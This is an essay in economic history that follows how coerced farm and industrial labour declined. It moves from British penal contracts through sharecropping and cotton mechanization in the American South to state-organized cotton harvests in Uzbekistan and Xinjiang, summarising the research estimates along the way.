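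In the same year, a separate reform gave the vote to many working men in towns and roughly doubled the electorate. In the 1874 election, unions pressed candidates to support repeal. The Conservatives won, and in 1875 Benjamin Disraeli's government abolished criminal penalties for most breaches of contract. Employers could still sue for damages, and gas and water workers could still go to prison if they broke their contracts knowing that this would cut off the public's supply.

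Industrial growth might have ended these penalties anyway. An older view is that they were left over from small workshops and farming, and that large modern firms did not need them. Workers in demand could also bargain their way out of them. In some coalfields they won contracts that either side could end almost at once, which left employers with little to prosecute.

But Parliament extended the penalties as industry grew, and textile, iron and coal employers all used them. Prosecutions peaked in the boom of the early 1870s, a few years before repeal. The northern United States had largely stopped jailing free adult workers for quitting by the early nineteenth century, when it had far less industry than Britain. Most white men there could soon vote, although cheap land also gave workers an alternative to wage labor.

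Industrial growth contributed indirectly to the repeal of penal contracts by bringing workers together in towns and large workplaces where they could organize. Because repeal happened only once, no statistical test can separate the effects of unions, the vote, and growth itself. The sequence of events suggests that politics was the immediate cause. Penal contracts had survived about 90 years of factory production, and Parliament abolished them eight years after it gave large numbers of urban workers the vote.

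## Sharecropping, the tractor and the cotton picker in the American South

Black men in the American South lost the vote during the same period that British workingmen gained it. For about a decade after the Civil War ended slavery, the federal government tried to protect freed people's political rights. It withdrew its last troops in 1877, after white landowners had regained control of the state governments, and by 1900 most southern states were using poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black men from voting. Planters still relied on hand labor to grow cotton and used the law to keep workers from leaving. They mechanized between the 1930s and the 1960s, partly because so many workers had left.

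### How landowners held their workers

Most freed families had no land, and many became sharecroppers. A landlord supplied a plot, a cabin, a mule and tools, and the family grew cotton and kept about half of it. Until the harvest they bought food on credit, often from the landlord, who also kept the accounts. If their share didn't cover the debt, the rest carried over to the next year. Using force to stop a debtor from leaving was peonage, which Congress had banned in 1867. Some states evaded the ban by prosecuting workers for fraud if they took an advance and then quit. The Supreme Court struck down Alabama's law in 1911, but Georgia and Florida kept similar ones into the 1940s.

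Vagrancy laws made it a crime to be jobless and homeless. States also leased convicts, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations, so a man who could not pay a small fine might end up working under guard for a private company. Alabama leased convicts until 1928. Violence backed up the law. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) cites anthropologists who found that landlords used threats of violence to control workers, but that a landlord's reputation for violence affected which tenants he could attract.

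Enticement laws punished employers instead of workers. A planter who hired someone already under contract to another planter committed a crime and could be fined. In North Carolina in 1911, a Black worker named John Bridges quit after a dispute over wages, and his former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court. Such laws lowered what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the worker's outside option, meaning what he could expect to get by leaving.

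Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated the effect of these fines, which states changed at different times between 1875 and 1930. Courts applied many labor laws erratically to Black workers, but both parties in these cases were usually white landowners, so the written law was more likely to matter. Raising the fine by $13, or about 10 percent, lowered a Black sharecropper's chance of moving by 12 percent and daily farm wages by about a cent. The estimate for moves relies on the work histories of 172 Black tenants in one Arkansas county. The fine changed only twice there, so other events in those years could have influenced the estimate.

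Historians disagree about how trapped these workers were. W. E. B. Du Bois called the South an armed camp for intimidating Black people, while the economic historian Gavin Wright maintains that it "was not a prison". Day laborers moved often, and farm wages were similar across the southern states, which suggests that planters competed for workers. Sharecroppers under contract had less freedom, and those held for debt had very little. Southern farm labor ranged from bondage to badly paid free work, and many families experienced both.

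### Annual contracts and the tractor

Northern farmers mechanized wheat threshing in the nineteenth century. By the 1920s, tractors could do much of the plowing and cultivating on a cotton farm and reduce the labor it needed by about 30 percent. Southern planters bought few tractors, and those with the largest estates, who could best afford them, were especially slow to adopt them.

Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, attributes the slow adoption of tractors to the annual labor contract. Picking still took more workers than any other task, and a planter who waited until September to hire them might find none, so he signed up families for the whole year. Suppose, hypothetically, that a plantation needs 15 workers in spring and 30 at harvest, and that each costs $200 a year. A tractor reduces the spring requirement to 10, but the planter still has to keep 30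 workers for the harvest, so his wage bill remains $6,000. If he could hire by the season at $100 a worker, the tractor would save him $500 a year because he would need five fewer workers each spring.

Whatley argues that higher labor costs under this system could lead planters to divide their land into more small tenancies, which were hard to mechanize, rather than buy machines. In *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (Whatley 1987), he adds that annual contracts delayed the invention of a mechanical picker. Like the tractor, a picker would still have left planters needing people to hoe weeds in the spring.

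California growers hired by the season and mechanized earlier, as Whatley's argument predicts, but they also had large, flat, dry fields. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, trace the Southern contracts partly to the weather. Western growers had about three times as many hours to pick their crop as growers in the Mississippi Delta, and five times as many as those in the Southeast, where rain could ruin open cotton. Having families live beside the fields reduced that risk. So the comparison with California doesn't show how much of the South's delay was due to the contracts and how much to the climate.

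### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Neither comparison shows what planters would have done if their workers had suddenly left. In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, the Red Cross housed 45 percent of the Black population and 26 percent of the white population in refugee camps, which local planters effectively ran.

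Planters tried hard to keep their workers. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees, and at one camp in Greenville, Mississippi, laborers had to wear tags to get food. In May, National Guardsmen whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape a camp. The Red Cross told plantation owners to apply if they wanted "their labor to be returned", and then issued passes to the refugees. The Delta & Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton growers, set up its own camp and brought its workers there by special train.

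Many left anyway. The flood had driven them from their homes, which made it easier to go north, and the abuse in the camps discredited planters who had promised to protect them. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, reported the abuses and listed jobs in northern cities. On Saturday nights, crowds gathered at the Greenville station to see people off. An engineering magazine reported that by November up to four-fifths of the families had left parts of the Delta where no crop could be grown that year, and that farm machinery salesmen were busy there.

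Hornbeck and Naidu used the flood to test whether losing workers leads to mechanization. They followed 163 cotton counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. For each year they estimated

outcome = β × (share of the county flooded) + county effect + state-by-year effect + controls.

This is close to the method Saleh used for Egypt, except that each state has its own year effect. The controls allow trends to differ with a county's pre-flood value of the outcome, location, ruggedness, suitability for cotton and corn, and distance from the river. The coefficient β then compares a completely flooded county with a similar unflooded one. The table converts the estimates to percentages, relative to 1920 for population and 1925 for farming.

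| Difference in a fully flooded county | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of population | −13% | −15% | −14% |
| Value of farm equipment | −7% | +46% | +124% |
| Number of tractors | +60% | +159% | +58% |
| Average farm size | +4% | +20% | +106% |

The 1930 estimates for equipment and farm size, and the 1970 estimate for population, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The large increases in tractors started from a very low base, so the 1940 estimate amounts to only about four extra tractors per hundred farms.

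Census records that follow individuals from 1920 to 1930 show that Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have left their county, and 7 points more likely to have left the South. White residents were not clearly more likely to leave. Other white people moved in, so the total population hardly changed, but the new workers probably cost planters more than the workers who had left.

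Replacing equipment destroyed by the flood with newer models does not seem to explain why the flooded counties mechanized more. If it did, investment should have jumped at once, and the dry counties should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. But there was no gap in 1930, and the one that opened later kept growing. Farmers in the flooded counties also replaced the mules and horses they had lost, and only later gave them up. The flood did not make the soil more productive either, since cotton and corn yields per acre hardly changed.

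Flooded counties already had larger Black populations and more valuable farmland before the flood, so they might have developed differently even without it. Hornbeck and Naidu therefore compared counties near other big southern rivers with counties farther away. The riverside counties had much the same initial differences, but without a flood they did not lose Black residents or mechanize faster. The results also held when Hornbeck and Naidu controlled for plantation farming and for New Deal spending, which paid some landlords to reduce their cotton acreage.

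The evidence is strongest up to 1940. After that, plantation counties elsewhere in the South also mechanized faster than their neighbors, and the mechanical picker suited flat river land. Some of the large gap in 1970 might therefore have appeared even without the flood.

Landowners in the flooded counties did not expect machines to earn them more than cheap workers who could not easily leave. The price of farmland there did not jump after the flood. It should have if machines had already been the better choice and planters had merely been slow to notice. Delta & Pine Land's profits did not rise either. The company tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, partly because it feared public anger over the lost jobs.

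This is the best evidence that losing such workers causes employers to mechanize. It does not show how much of the effect came from the workers being coerced, because employers who lose low-wage free workers also have a reason to buy machines. The planters' use of guards and passes suggests that force had helped keep labor cheap.

### The mechanical picker

Farms with tractors still needed people to pick the cotton by hand. Inventors had worked on picking machines for a century, and the brothers John and Mack Rust had a promising one in the 1930s. But no company sold a practical model in quantity until International Harvester began commercial production in 1948. Its machine moved down the rows and pulled the cotton from the plants with wet, barbed spindles.

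The table combines cost estimates from *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke 2003) with adoption dates from *"Machinery Has Completely Taken Over"* (Heinicke and Grove 2008). Costs are in cents per pound of cotton fiber at 1960 prices. The West means California, Arizona and New Mexico, and the Delta states include all of Mississippi, Arkansas, Louisiana and Missouri.

| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Year machines picked 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
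|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

Growers bought pickers sooner where the machines saved more money. High yields lowered the cost per pound of picking by machine, and western yields were almost double those in the Southeast. The dry West also had fewer weeds. In the South, people weeded by hand until herbicides improved in the late 1950s, so a planter with a picker still needed workers in spring. Congress also helped by paying for a research program, from 1946, to adapt cotton plants, gins and farming methods to the machine. International Harvester estimated in 1947 that it could sell about 7,000 pickers in all, but by 1963 it had sold over 24,000.

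The pattern suggests that southern customs and labor laws did little to slow the spread of the mechanical picker once it was on sale. The Delta and the Southeast had similar histories of sharecropping and racial discrimination, yet the Delta states reached the 10 percent mark only two years after the West, and the Southeast took seven years longer. Heinicke and Grove accept that the old labor system may have delayed the machine's invention, as Whatley argues. A company deciding whether to build a mechanical picker needed customers, and southern planters had long had low-paid workers to pick their cotton.

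Some planters still preferred hand pickers to machines. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, but a 50,000-acre plantation in Arkansas did not start using machines until the late 1950s. According to the conference paper *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*, planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas brought in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964. They were also buying machines during this period.

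### Did workers leave before the machines came?

Black families began leaving the land long before the mechanical cotton picker arrived, though many people remember the machine as what drove them off. Large numbers of Black southerners went north during the First World War, and many more during the Second, when factories needed them. Real pay for picking cotton more than doubled during that second war and stayed high afterward. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley 2000) argues that machines came to the Delta after workers had left for better opportunities. In South Carolina in 1950, between 75 and 100 growers bought pickers in case they ran short of labor, but continued to have their cotton picked by hand.

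Economists have tried to measure how much of the fall in hand picking came from cheaper machines and how much from better wages elsewhere. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed almost four-fifths of the fall to better wages elsewhere. Grove and Heinicke reversed this result using better data on 12 states between 1949 and 1964, including the costs of recruiting, transporting and housing pickers. The table shows both studies' estimates of each cause's share.

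| Estimate | Cheaper machines | Higher outside wages |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev | 21% | 79% |
| Holley | 40% | 60% |
| Grove and Heinicke, main model | 47% | 4% |
| Grove and Heinicke, alternative model | 10% | 26% |
| Heinicke and Grove, South only | 41% | 11% |

Peterson and Kislev, like Holley, divided the whole decline between two causes. Grove and Heinicke also counted falling cotton prices and other influences, so their shares for those two causes do not add up to 100 percent. For the South alone, they attributed 24 percent of the decline to falling cotton prices. The Soil Bank, a federal program that paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–1958 and again in 1964, also sharply reduced the demand for pickers in those years.

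Grove and Heinicke's two models differ only in whether a bigger crop per acre makes growers want more pickers. It almost certainly does, which favors the main model. But the estimates are quite uncertain, since this one assumption changes the machine's share from 10 to 47 percent. States with high yields also tended to have high factory wages, so the data can't separate their effects well.

Grove and Heinicke's other evidence is that the real rate growers paid per hundred pounds picked fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964. If workers had mainly been leaving for better jobs, growers should have had to pay more to keep the rest. But yields rose by 81 percent over the same period, and a picker can gather more in an hour when there is more cotton on the plants, so hourly earnings may have fallen less than the rate per pound.

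The timing reconciles much of the disagreement. Wartime jobs drew workers away in the 1940s, before planters could buy a mechanical picker, and the resulting labor shortage gave manufacturers and planters a reason to want one. Heinicke and Grove find that machines displaced southern hand pickers mostly after 1959, when the amount of cotton picked by hand fell well below total output. People who left in 1943 were therefore mostly taking better jobs, while many who left in 1962 no longer had work in the cotton fields.

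Jerome (2020) describes how planters and officials in the Mississippi Delta responded to the postwar rise in labor costs. Through the Delta Council, they promoted mechanization and tried to fit Black workers to the new economy while preserving segregation. They accepted that they would need fewer workers but still wanted to control those who stayed.

### Paternalism and federal welfare

Planters had used favors as well as force to keep workers. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers gave loyal service in return for benefits other than wages. A planter might pay a doctor, lend money, or speak to the sheriff for a worker in trouble. Alston and Ferrie (1999) single out protection from violence among these benefits. Black workers needed a powerful white patron because they had almost no civil rights,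 and planters benefited because loyal workers stayed longer and needed less supervision.

The bargain was valuable to workers only while they had no other source of security. Federal pensions or relief payments could have provided some of the same security without the planter. Alston and Ferrie argue that southern members of Congress therefore resisted the welfare programs of the 1930s to keep farm labor cheap and dependent on landlords. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, the two main occupations of Black southerners. One-party rule kept southern Democrats in office for decades, which gave them seniority and control of important committees.

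Once machines picked the cotton, planters had less reason to keep workers loyal and dependent on them. Alston and Ferrie conclude that, as a result, southern politicians stopped blocking federal welfare, which allowed it to expand in the 1960s.

The argument explains the exclusions of the 1930s better than the timing of the antipoverty laws of the 1960s. In the Southeast, machines picked only about a tenth of the cotton in 1960 and did not reach 90 percent until around 1969. Many planters there still needed hand labor when Congress passed the main antipoverty laws in 1964 and 1965. Those years also brought the civil rights movement and a landslide victory for northern liberals, either of which could have weakened southern resistance. Mechanization probably made southern politicians less determined to fight the laws, but it is hard to say how much that mattered.

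### What happened to the displaced workers

Some displaced workers followed relatives to northern and western cities, where they often faced segregated housing and high unemployment. Grove and Heinicke cite an estimate that the picker alone caused at most a quarter of the Black migration of the 1950s. Others stayed in the rural South or moved to nearby towns, and may have been worse off, since people with more schooling were more likely to leave. Mae Bertha Carter, who had lived on a cotton farm, recalled that her family "was told to leave" around the time the pickers arrived. The federal government had paid for research on mechanizing cotton and paid farmers to grow less of it, but Congress did not pass proposals to retrain or relocate displaced workers.

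As planters needed fewer workers, eviction became an easier way to punish people who claimed their rights. In 1960, landowners in Fayette County, Tennessee, evicted Black sharecroppers who had registered to vote, and some families spent the winter in tents. In 1962, Fannie Lou Hamer lost her job and home on a Mississippi plantation the day she tried to register. That autumn, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, where activists were registering Black voters, stopped distributing federal surplus food to some 20,000 people. Planters had once tried to keep aid from making workers independent, but as their need for labor fell, cutting off aid could also encourage people to leave.

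Black southerners regained the vote through their own campaign and the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967. Planters may have opposed Black voting less because they needed less labor, but they had as much reason as before to resist it where Black voters could form a majority. By 1967, machines were picking about 90 percent of the American cotton crop. That year, the federal minimum wage first covered many farm workers, at a dollar an hour, and Delta planters replaced many of their remaining field hands with herbicides.

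## State-run cotton harvests in Uzbekistan and Xinjiang

By 1967, machines were picking about 90 percent of American cotton, and the Soviet Union had spent almost a decade trying to mechanize its own harvest in Central Asia. Soviet officials still sent schoolchildren and factory workers into the fields every autumn, and Uzbekistan, the region's largest grower, continued this long after independence in 1991. Officials have also organized workers to pick cotton in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. A government can spread the burden of coercion over schools, offices and taxpayers, and it may want something from coerced workers besides their output.

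### The Soviet drive for machines

According to Pomfret's *State-directed diffusion of technology* (2002), the Soviet government bought two cotton-picking machines designed by the Rust brothers, who were American inventors, in 1936. By 1949 Soviet factories were mass-producing their own model. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then backed Tajik officials who wanted to plant cotton in narrow rows. Factories stopped making the existing machine in 1954, and engineers took several years to design a replacement. The main drive to mechanize began in 1958, and by 1963 factories were building about 7,000 machines a year.

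The table gives official figures for the percentage of the crop that machines picked in the three main cotton republics.

| Year | Uzbek | Turkmen | Tajik | Machines in the Uzbek republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 23% | not available | 14% | 21,800 |
| 1970 | 33% | 32% | 22% | 26,100 |
| 1975 | 46% | 47% | 28% | 28,700 |
| 1980 | 63% | 52% | 36% | 36,600 |
| 1986 | 42% | 47% | 22% | 37,900 |

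Machines were picking three-quarters of the cotton crop in California by 1959 and in South Carolina by 1968. None of these three republics ever reached that level. The machine-picked share in Uzbekistan peaked at 68 percent in 1981 and fell to 31 percent by 1984. Pomfret suspects even these figures are too high, because officials were eager to report modern methods.

The political scientist Gregory Gleason thought politicians held back machines so that displaced peasants would not crowd into the cities. Pomfret replies that the farms received plenty of machines and left many of them idle. In 1962 the Uzbek republic had enough machines to harvest a third of its cotton, but used them to harvest only 11 percent. *Cotton Combines (Tajikistan)*, from the University of Oxford's Cabinet, adds that some farm managers deliberately disabled machines, although spare parts and trained mechanics were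 also scarce.

Pomfret's explanation is that factor prices, the costs of labor and machines relative to each other, did not justify the machines. In simplified form, a machine is worth using if

w × L × Q > C,

where w is the cost of a day's labor, L is the number of days the machine saves on each ton, Q is how many tons it picks in a season, and C is its full cost, including the cotton it wastes or spoils. L was high, since a machine cut the labor needed for harvesting by at least 95 percent. But w was very low. In 1972 casual pickers earned five kopeks a kilogram, or around two US cents a pound at the official exchange rate. Machine picking in the United States in 1964 cost between 3.1 cents a pound in California and 8.9 cents in North Carolina, so Pomfret concludes that picking by hand was probably cheaper.

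The comparison may be less favorable to hand-picking than it looks. Soviet pickers were paid for cotton with the seeds still in it, and only about a third of that weight is fiber. The American costs closely match Grove and Heinicke's estimates per pound of fiber. If the American figures are for fiber, Soviet hand-picking cost about six cents per pound of fiber, more than machine picking in California. A lower and perhaps more realistic value for the ruble would reduce that cost. The idle machines are better evidence, because managers left them unused even when they were already on the farm and practically free.

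Pomfret estimates the waste by pricing the machines at $6,000 to $10,000 each, which is what similar ones sold for in the United States. At those prices, the more than 60,000 machines that Soviet factories built in the 1960s cost $360 million to $600 million. Adding production over the next two decades brings the total to at least $1 billion in 1960s prices. This estimate treats the machines as nearly worthless, although according to official figures they picked most of the Uzbek crop around 1980. They must have saved some labor, so the true waste may have been smaller, even though the estimate leaves out design costs.

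Labor was also cheap for the farms partly because the state conscripted it. In both 1986 and 1987, at least 650,000 schoolchildren and 140,000 college and vocational students picked cotton in the Uzbek republic. They missed weeks of school, but farm managers paid only the casual rate for their work. Most of the farms' own pickers were women, and in 1962 some 400,000 of about a million collective farm members took no part in the harvest. The men who ran the farms had little to gain by sparing others this work. Output targets also made them reluctant to waste cotton, and they feared that larger fields for the machines would take land from families' private plots.

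### Conscription after independence

Pomfret acknowledges that compulsion may have weakened the incentive to save labor under central planning. He replies that the end of planning should have removed that disincentive, yet farms used machines even less in the 1990s. But the Uzbek government kept conscripting pickers. People picked 96.5 percent of the 1999 crop by hand, and the country's factories made only 278 harvesting machines that year, compared with about 2,000 a year in the 1980s. The years after 1991 are therefore a poor test of what farms would have done if they had had to attract workers.

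The World Bank's *Assessing the Social Impact of Cotton Harvest Mechanization in Uzbekistan* (2016) describes a system in which many farmers had to grow cotton. The government set the amount each year and bought the crop at a price it also set. Cotton exports then earned the state foreign currency. Pannier's *Is Cotton Back in Fashion in Uzbekistan?* (2026) puts the number of people conscripted for the harvest at one to two million a year, including schoolchildren, students, teachers and other public employees. Campaigners estimated the number at one million in a 2017 letter, reported in Asia-Plus' *Human rights activists call for pressure on Uzbekistan* (2017).

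The state needed few guards to do this because it could pass orders down through governors and the heads of schools, offices and hospitals, who already controlled people's jobs. Much of the burden fell on the pickers and the people they normally served. Uzbek Forum's *Unfinished work in the fight against forced labor* (2020) includes messages from Samarkand firefighters who had to pay about $2.20 a day for bad food while they picked cotton in 2019. When they complained, their superiors asked whether they wanted to lose their jobs. Other people paid someone to pick in their place.

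Kazakhstan freed its cotton sector from most state control in the 1990s. Bilal, Tadjiev and Djanibekov (2024) compared it with Uzbekistan in *The adoption of cotton combine services and farm technical efficiency*, using a survey of 511 cotton growers in the two countries. In the 2018 harvest, 54 percent of the Kazakh growers used harvesting machines and none of the Uzbek growers did. Farm size does not explain the gap, because the Uzbek farms had nearly twice as much cotton land on average. Bilal and colleagues say that conscription had kept hand-picking cheap in Uzbekistan, much as Whatley thought labor arrangements in the American South delayed machines there. But Kazakhstan is also a richer country where labor costs more, and the Uzbek sample came from only two districts near Samarkand. The survey is consistent with the idea that conscription delayed mechanization, but it does not show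 by how much.

### How conscription ended

Western clothing companies had boycotted Uzbek cotton for years before the government gave up conscription. Pannier dates the start of the campaign to 2009, while BEARR's *The cotton curse* dates the boycott to 2006. The boycott eventually included 331 brands, among them Adidas, H&M and Levi Strauss. The government changed its policy only after Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president in late 2016. He had once run the harvest, and in 2017 he said publicly that the government had never paid the pickers a salary.

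The Uzbek government first stopped sending children to the fields, then banned the recruitment of students, teachers, doctors and nurses. It also raised pickers' pay from 200 soums a kilogram in 2015 to between 1,000 and 1,500 in 2020, according to the ILO's *2020 third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2021). Even after high inflation, this was a large increase in real pay. The average picker in 2020 earned about $150 for 21 days' work. Lillis reports in *Uzbekistan* that the government also toughened the penalties for coercing people, so officials who had once risked punishment for delivering too little cotton could now be punished for forcing people to pick it.

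The ILO had been monitoring the harvest since 2015 under an agreement with the World Bank. In 2020 it surveyed 8,000 people by telephone, after longer interviews to find out what kinds of pressure people faced. It counted pickers as forced if someone had threatened them or if they believed they would lose something, such as a job or welfare payments, by refusing. It also counted paid substitutes, on the assumption that the people they replaced had been under pressure. By this measure the forced share fell from about 14 percent in the mid-2010s to 4 percent in 2020, which was still some 80,000 of around two million pickers. *Uzbek cotton is free from systemic child labor and forced labor* (Kun.uz, 2022), which reports on a further 11,000 interviews, gives the share for 2021 as 1 percent.

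The ILO's early figures are well below the campaigners' estimate of a million forced pickers. Even if three million people had picked cotton, the ILO's 14 percent would be only 420,000. The campaigners may have counted everyone the state mobilized, whereas the ILO left out those who seemed willing to go. People in an authoritarian country may also hesitate to tell a stranger on the telephone that officials forced them to work. The decline is more certain, because activists who had spent years exposing forced labor reached the same conclusion. The Berlin-based Uzbek Forum for Human Rights found no systematic forced labor in the 2021 harvest, and the Cotton Campaign, the coalition behind the boycott, ended the boycott in 2022.

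It is harder to say which change mattered most. The boycott had run for at least seven years before the government reformed, so it was not enough by itself. But the new president wanted Uzbekistan to turn its cotton into yarn and clothing, and a textile industry that needed Western customers had more to lose from a boycott than a seller of raw cotton did. Higher pay made it possible to harvest the crop with volunteers. The pandemic also helped, because many Uzbeks who worked abroad came home in 2020 and needed money. In neighboring Turkmenistan, which has not had a similar reform, Olzhbaekova (2026) finds in *Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest* that teachers and health workers still pay part of their salaries to avoid picking.

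### Machines after the reform

Machines played almost no part in ending conscription. By 2016 the government had adopted a policy of mechanizing the harvest, and the prospect of machines may have made reform seem less risky, but the machines arrived later. In 2019 the national textile association bought 130 harvesting machines and hoped that machines would pick about 10 percent of the crop, according to Kun.uz's *Uztuqimachiliksanoat purchases 130 high-performance machines to harvest cotton* (2019). That year the ILO estimated that about 6 percent of pickers were forced to work, already less than half the earlier share.

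Once officials could no longer rely on conscripts, pickers became hard to find. Other seasonal jobs paid better, and in 2024 the rate of 1,500 soums a kilogram did not attract enough people. The government raised it to 2,500 soums and paid most of that from a state fund, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan raises cotton harvest payments to attract more workers* (2024). The new rate is about nine US cents a pound at recent exchange rates, compared with less than one cent in 1998 at the market exchange rate. Labor now cost many times more than in Pomfret's calculation, where low wages had made machines a poor buy.

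The government then bought machines quickly. The state news agency UzA's *Paxta terimida 2,7 mingta mashina safarbar etildi* (2026) reports 2,700 in use in the 2026 harvest. Of these, 1,100 were new that year and 1,378 dated from 2024 or 2025, so more than nine in ten arrived after the ILO found the 2021 harvest almost free of forced labor. Machines picked 52 percent of the cotton in 2025, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Agricultural machinery fleet to be expanded* (2026).

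Reports differ on how much of Uzbekistan's 2026 cotton crop was picked by machine. Euronews' *Uzbekistan sets higher 2027 cotton yield target after record harvest* (2026) gives an official figure of around 85 percent of a crop of just over five million tons. But Agriculture Ministry figures in The Times of Central Asia's *Cotton harvest* show that machines had picked 3.52 million of the 4.63 million tons harvested by October 22, or 76 percent. People had picked the other 1.11 million tons by hand, so even if machines picked everything after that date, their share of a five-million-ton crop could not exceed about 78 percent. The range of 75 to 80 percent in Radio Azattyq's *В Узбекистане заявили о планах полностью отказаться от ручного сбора хлопка* (2026) is more believable. The government plans to end hand picking from 2027 and to end cotton growing on nearly 53,000 hectares that large machines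 cannot reach.

The regional pattern also fits the labor-cost explanation. Pomfret mentions Jizzakh as a region where labor was scarce even in Soviet times, and machines picked 98.5 percent of its cotton in 2026. But farmers were responding to state policy as well as higher wages. The state chose the row spacing to suit the machines, subsidized the loans that paid for them and set the target. The Soviet government had done much the same, but this time the machines are evidently working, perhaps because the pickers they replace now cost much more.

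Some conscription persisted while hand-picking remained common. *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026), by the Uzbek Forum, describes 32 library employees in Bukhara who picked 1.5 tons of cotton on a single day in October 2025. They signed a statement that they had volunteered, but labor inspectors did not believe it and held the library's director liable. Bank staff were verbally ordered to pick on weekends or pay a substitute. *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* (2025) includes a teacher's account that officials had instructed staff to say they came freely. District governors still had to deliver about 4 percent of their cotton quota every day, so a shortage of volunteers gave them a reason to conscript pickers illegally. Machines did not end the old system, but they remove much of this incentive and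 may help prevent the system's return.

The same machines also replace pickers who wanted the work. In 2020, about 65 percent of pickers were women, and 60 percent of all pickers said the harvest was their only source of cash that year. Bilal, Djanibekov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanizing Cotton Harvesting in Uzbekistan* that rural women could become poorer unless they find other jobs. These women could already refuse to pick cotton, but losing their best-paid weeks could make it harder for them to turn down a bad job.

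### Farmers under quota

Uzbek officials still coerce farmers. Human Rights Watch (2026) and the Uzbek Forum interviewed 75 of them and found that the state continues to control what cotton and wheat growers produce. A 2020 decree abolished cotton quotas, but farmers' contracts still specify how much cotton to grow and on which land. Because farmers lease their land from the state, officials can threaten to take it away.

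Uzbek farmers already use combines to harvest wheat, so the wheat harvest is a good test of whether machines solve this problem. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *I'll Take Not Just Your Land, but Your Life* (2026) collects recordings and complaints from that summer's harvest. One governor threatened to lock up farmers who did not meet their wheat quotas within a few hours. A farmer in Bukhara who had filled his quota refused to deliver another 20 tons, and said the governor then kept combines out of his fields. Machines can replace the workers who harvest a crop, but the state still needs farmers to grow it on terms they might reject if they were free to.

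Silk production still depends on families feeding and tending silkworms by hand. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *State-Imposed Forced Labor and Exploitation in Uzbekistan's Silk Sector* (2026) is based on three years of monitoring and interviews with 85 farmers, home producers and company representatives. Local officials made cotton and grain farmers sign contracts, many of them blank, to supply cocoons, and threatened to end their leases if they delivered too few. Some farmers received nothing for their work. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the interviews do not show how common this is nationally, but the accounts come from 21 districts and describe the same method. The government sets a target for cocoons, and local officials use their control of land to meet it. Private companies buy the cocoons cheaply, so the state's coercion is partly for their benefit.

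### Labor transfers in Xinjiang

Uzbek officials have brought in Chinese specialists to help grow cotton in the desert with drip irrigation, which they call "Xinjiang technology." Xinjiang grows about nine-tenths of China's cotton and roughly a fifth of the world's. Chinese officials said that machines picked about 70 percent of the region's crop in 2020 and more than 85 percent in 2023. Nobody outside the government checks these figures, and Chinese diplomats have a reason to want them high. But the number of seasonal pickers from other provinces has fallen steeply, which also suggests that machines are doing more of the picking. Mechanization began on the large farms of the north. Hand-picking lasted longer in the south, where most Uyghurs live and many plots are small.

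For years, officials in southern Xinjiang recruited pickers through what the government calls the transfer of surplus rural labor. Local officials register villagers they consider underemployed, train them, and send them to jobs on farms or in factories, sometimes in other provinces. A 2020 Chinese government white paper reported an average of 2.76 million transfers a year between 2014 and 2019, more than 60 percent of them in the south. The researcher Adrian Zenz, using government documents and state media, calculated in 2020 that three mainly Uyghur areas had mobilized at least 570,000 people to pick cotton in 2018. The documents describe recruitment targets and officials who traveled with the pickers, supervised them, and gave them political instruction. In one state media account found by the BBC, villagers were unwilling to go until officials came back to do "thought education work."

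This is strong evidence that the state organized the work on a large scale and pressured people to accept it, but much weaker evidence of how many were unwilling. The 570,000 figure includes everyone who went through the program, and some villagers probably wanted the wages. But from 2017 the state detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, by many estimates a million or more, and refusing an official's offer of work could look like disloyalty. Under those conditions, a signed contract is weak evidence of consent. In 2022 the UN human rights office found indications of coercion in Xinjiang's labor programs. Since June of that year, the United States has by law presumed that any goods from the region involve forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise.

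The Chinese government denies that there is forced labor in Xinjiang. It says that the transfers are voluntary poverty relief with contracts and fair pay, and that its critics, Zenz in particular, are hostile to China. Zenz works for an anti-communist foundation in Washington, so his interpretations deserve some caution, but the documents he relies on come mostly from the Chinese authorities. The denial is hard to check because the government does not allow free interviews. Several international auditing firms stopped inspecting workplaces in Xinjiang in 2020 because workers could not speak openly. In Uzbekistan, by contrast, the ILO interviewed thousands of pickers and the government gave activists badges to visit the fields.

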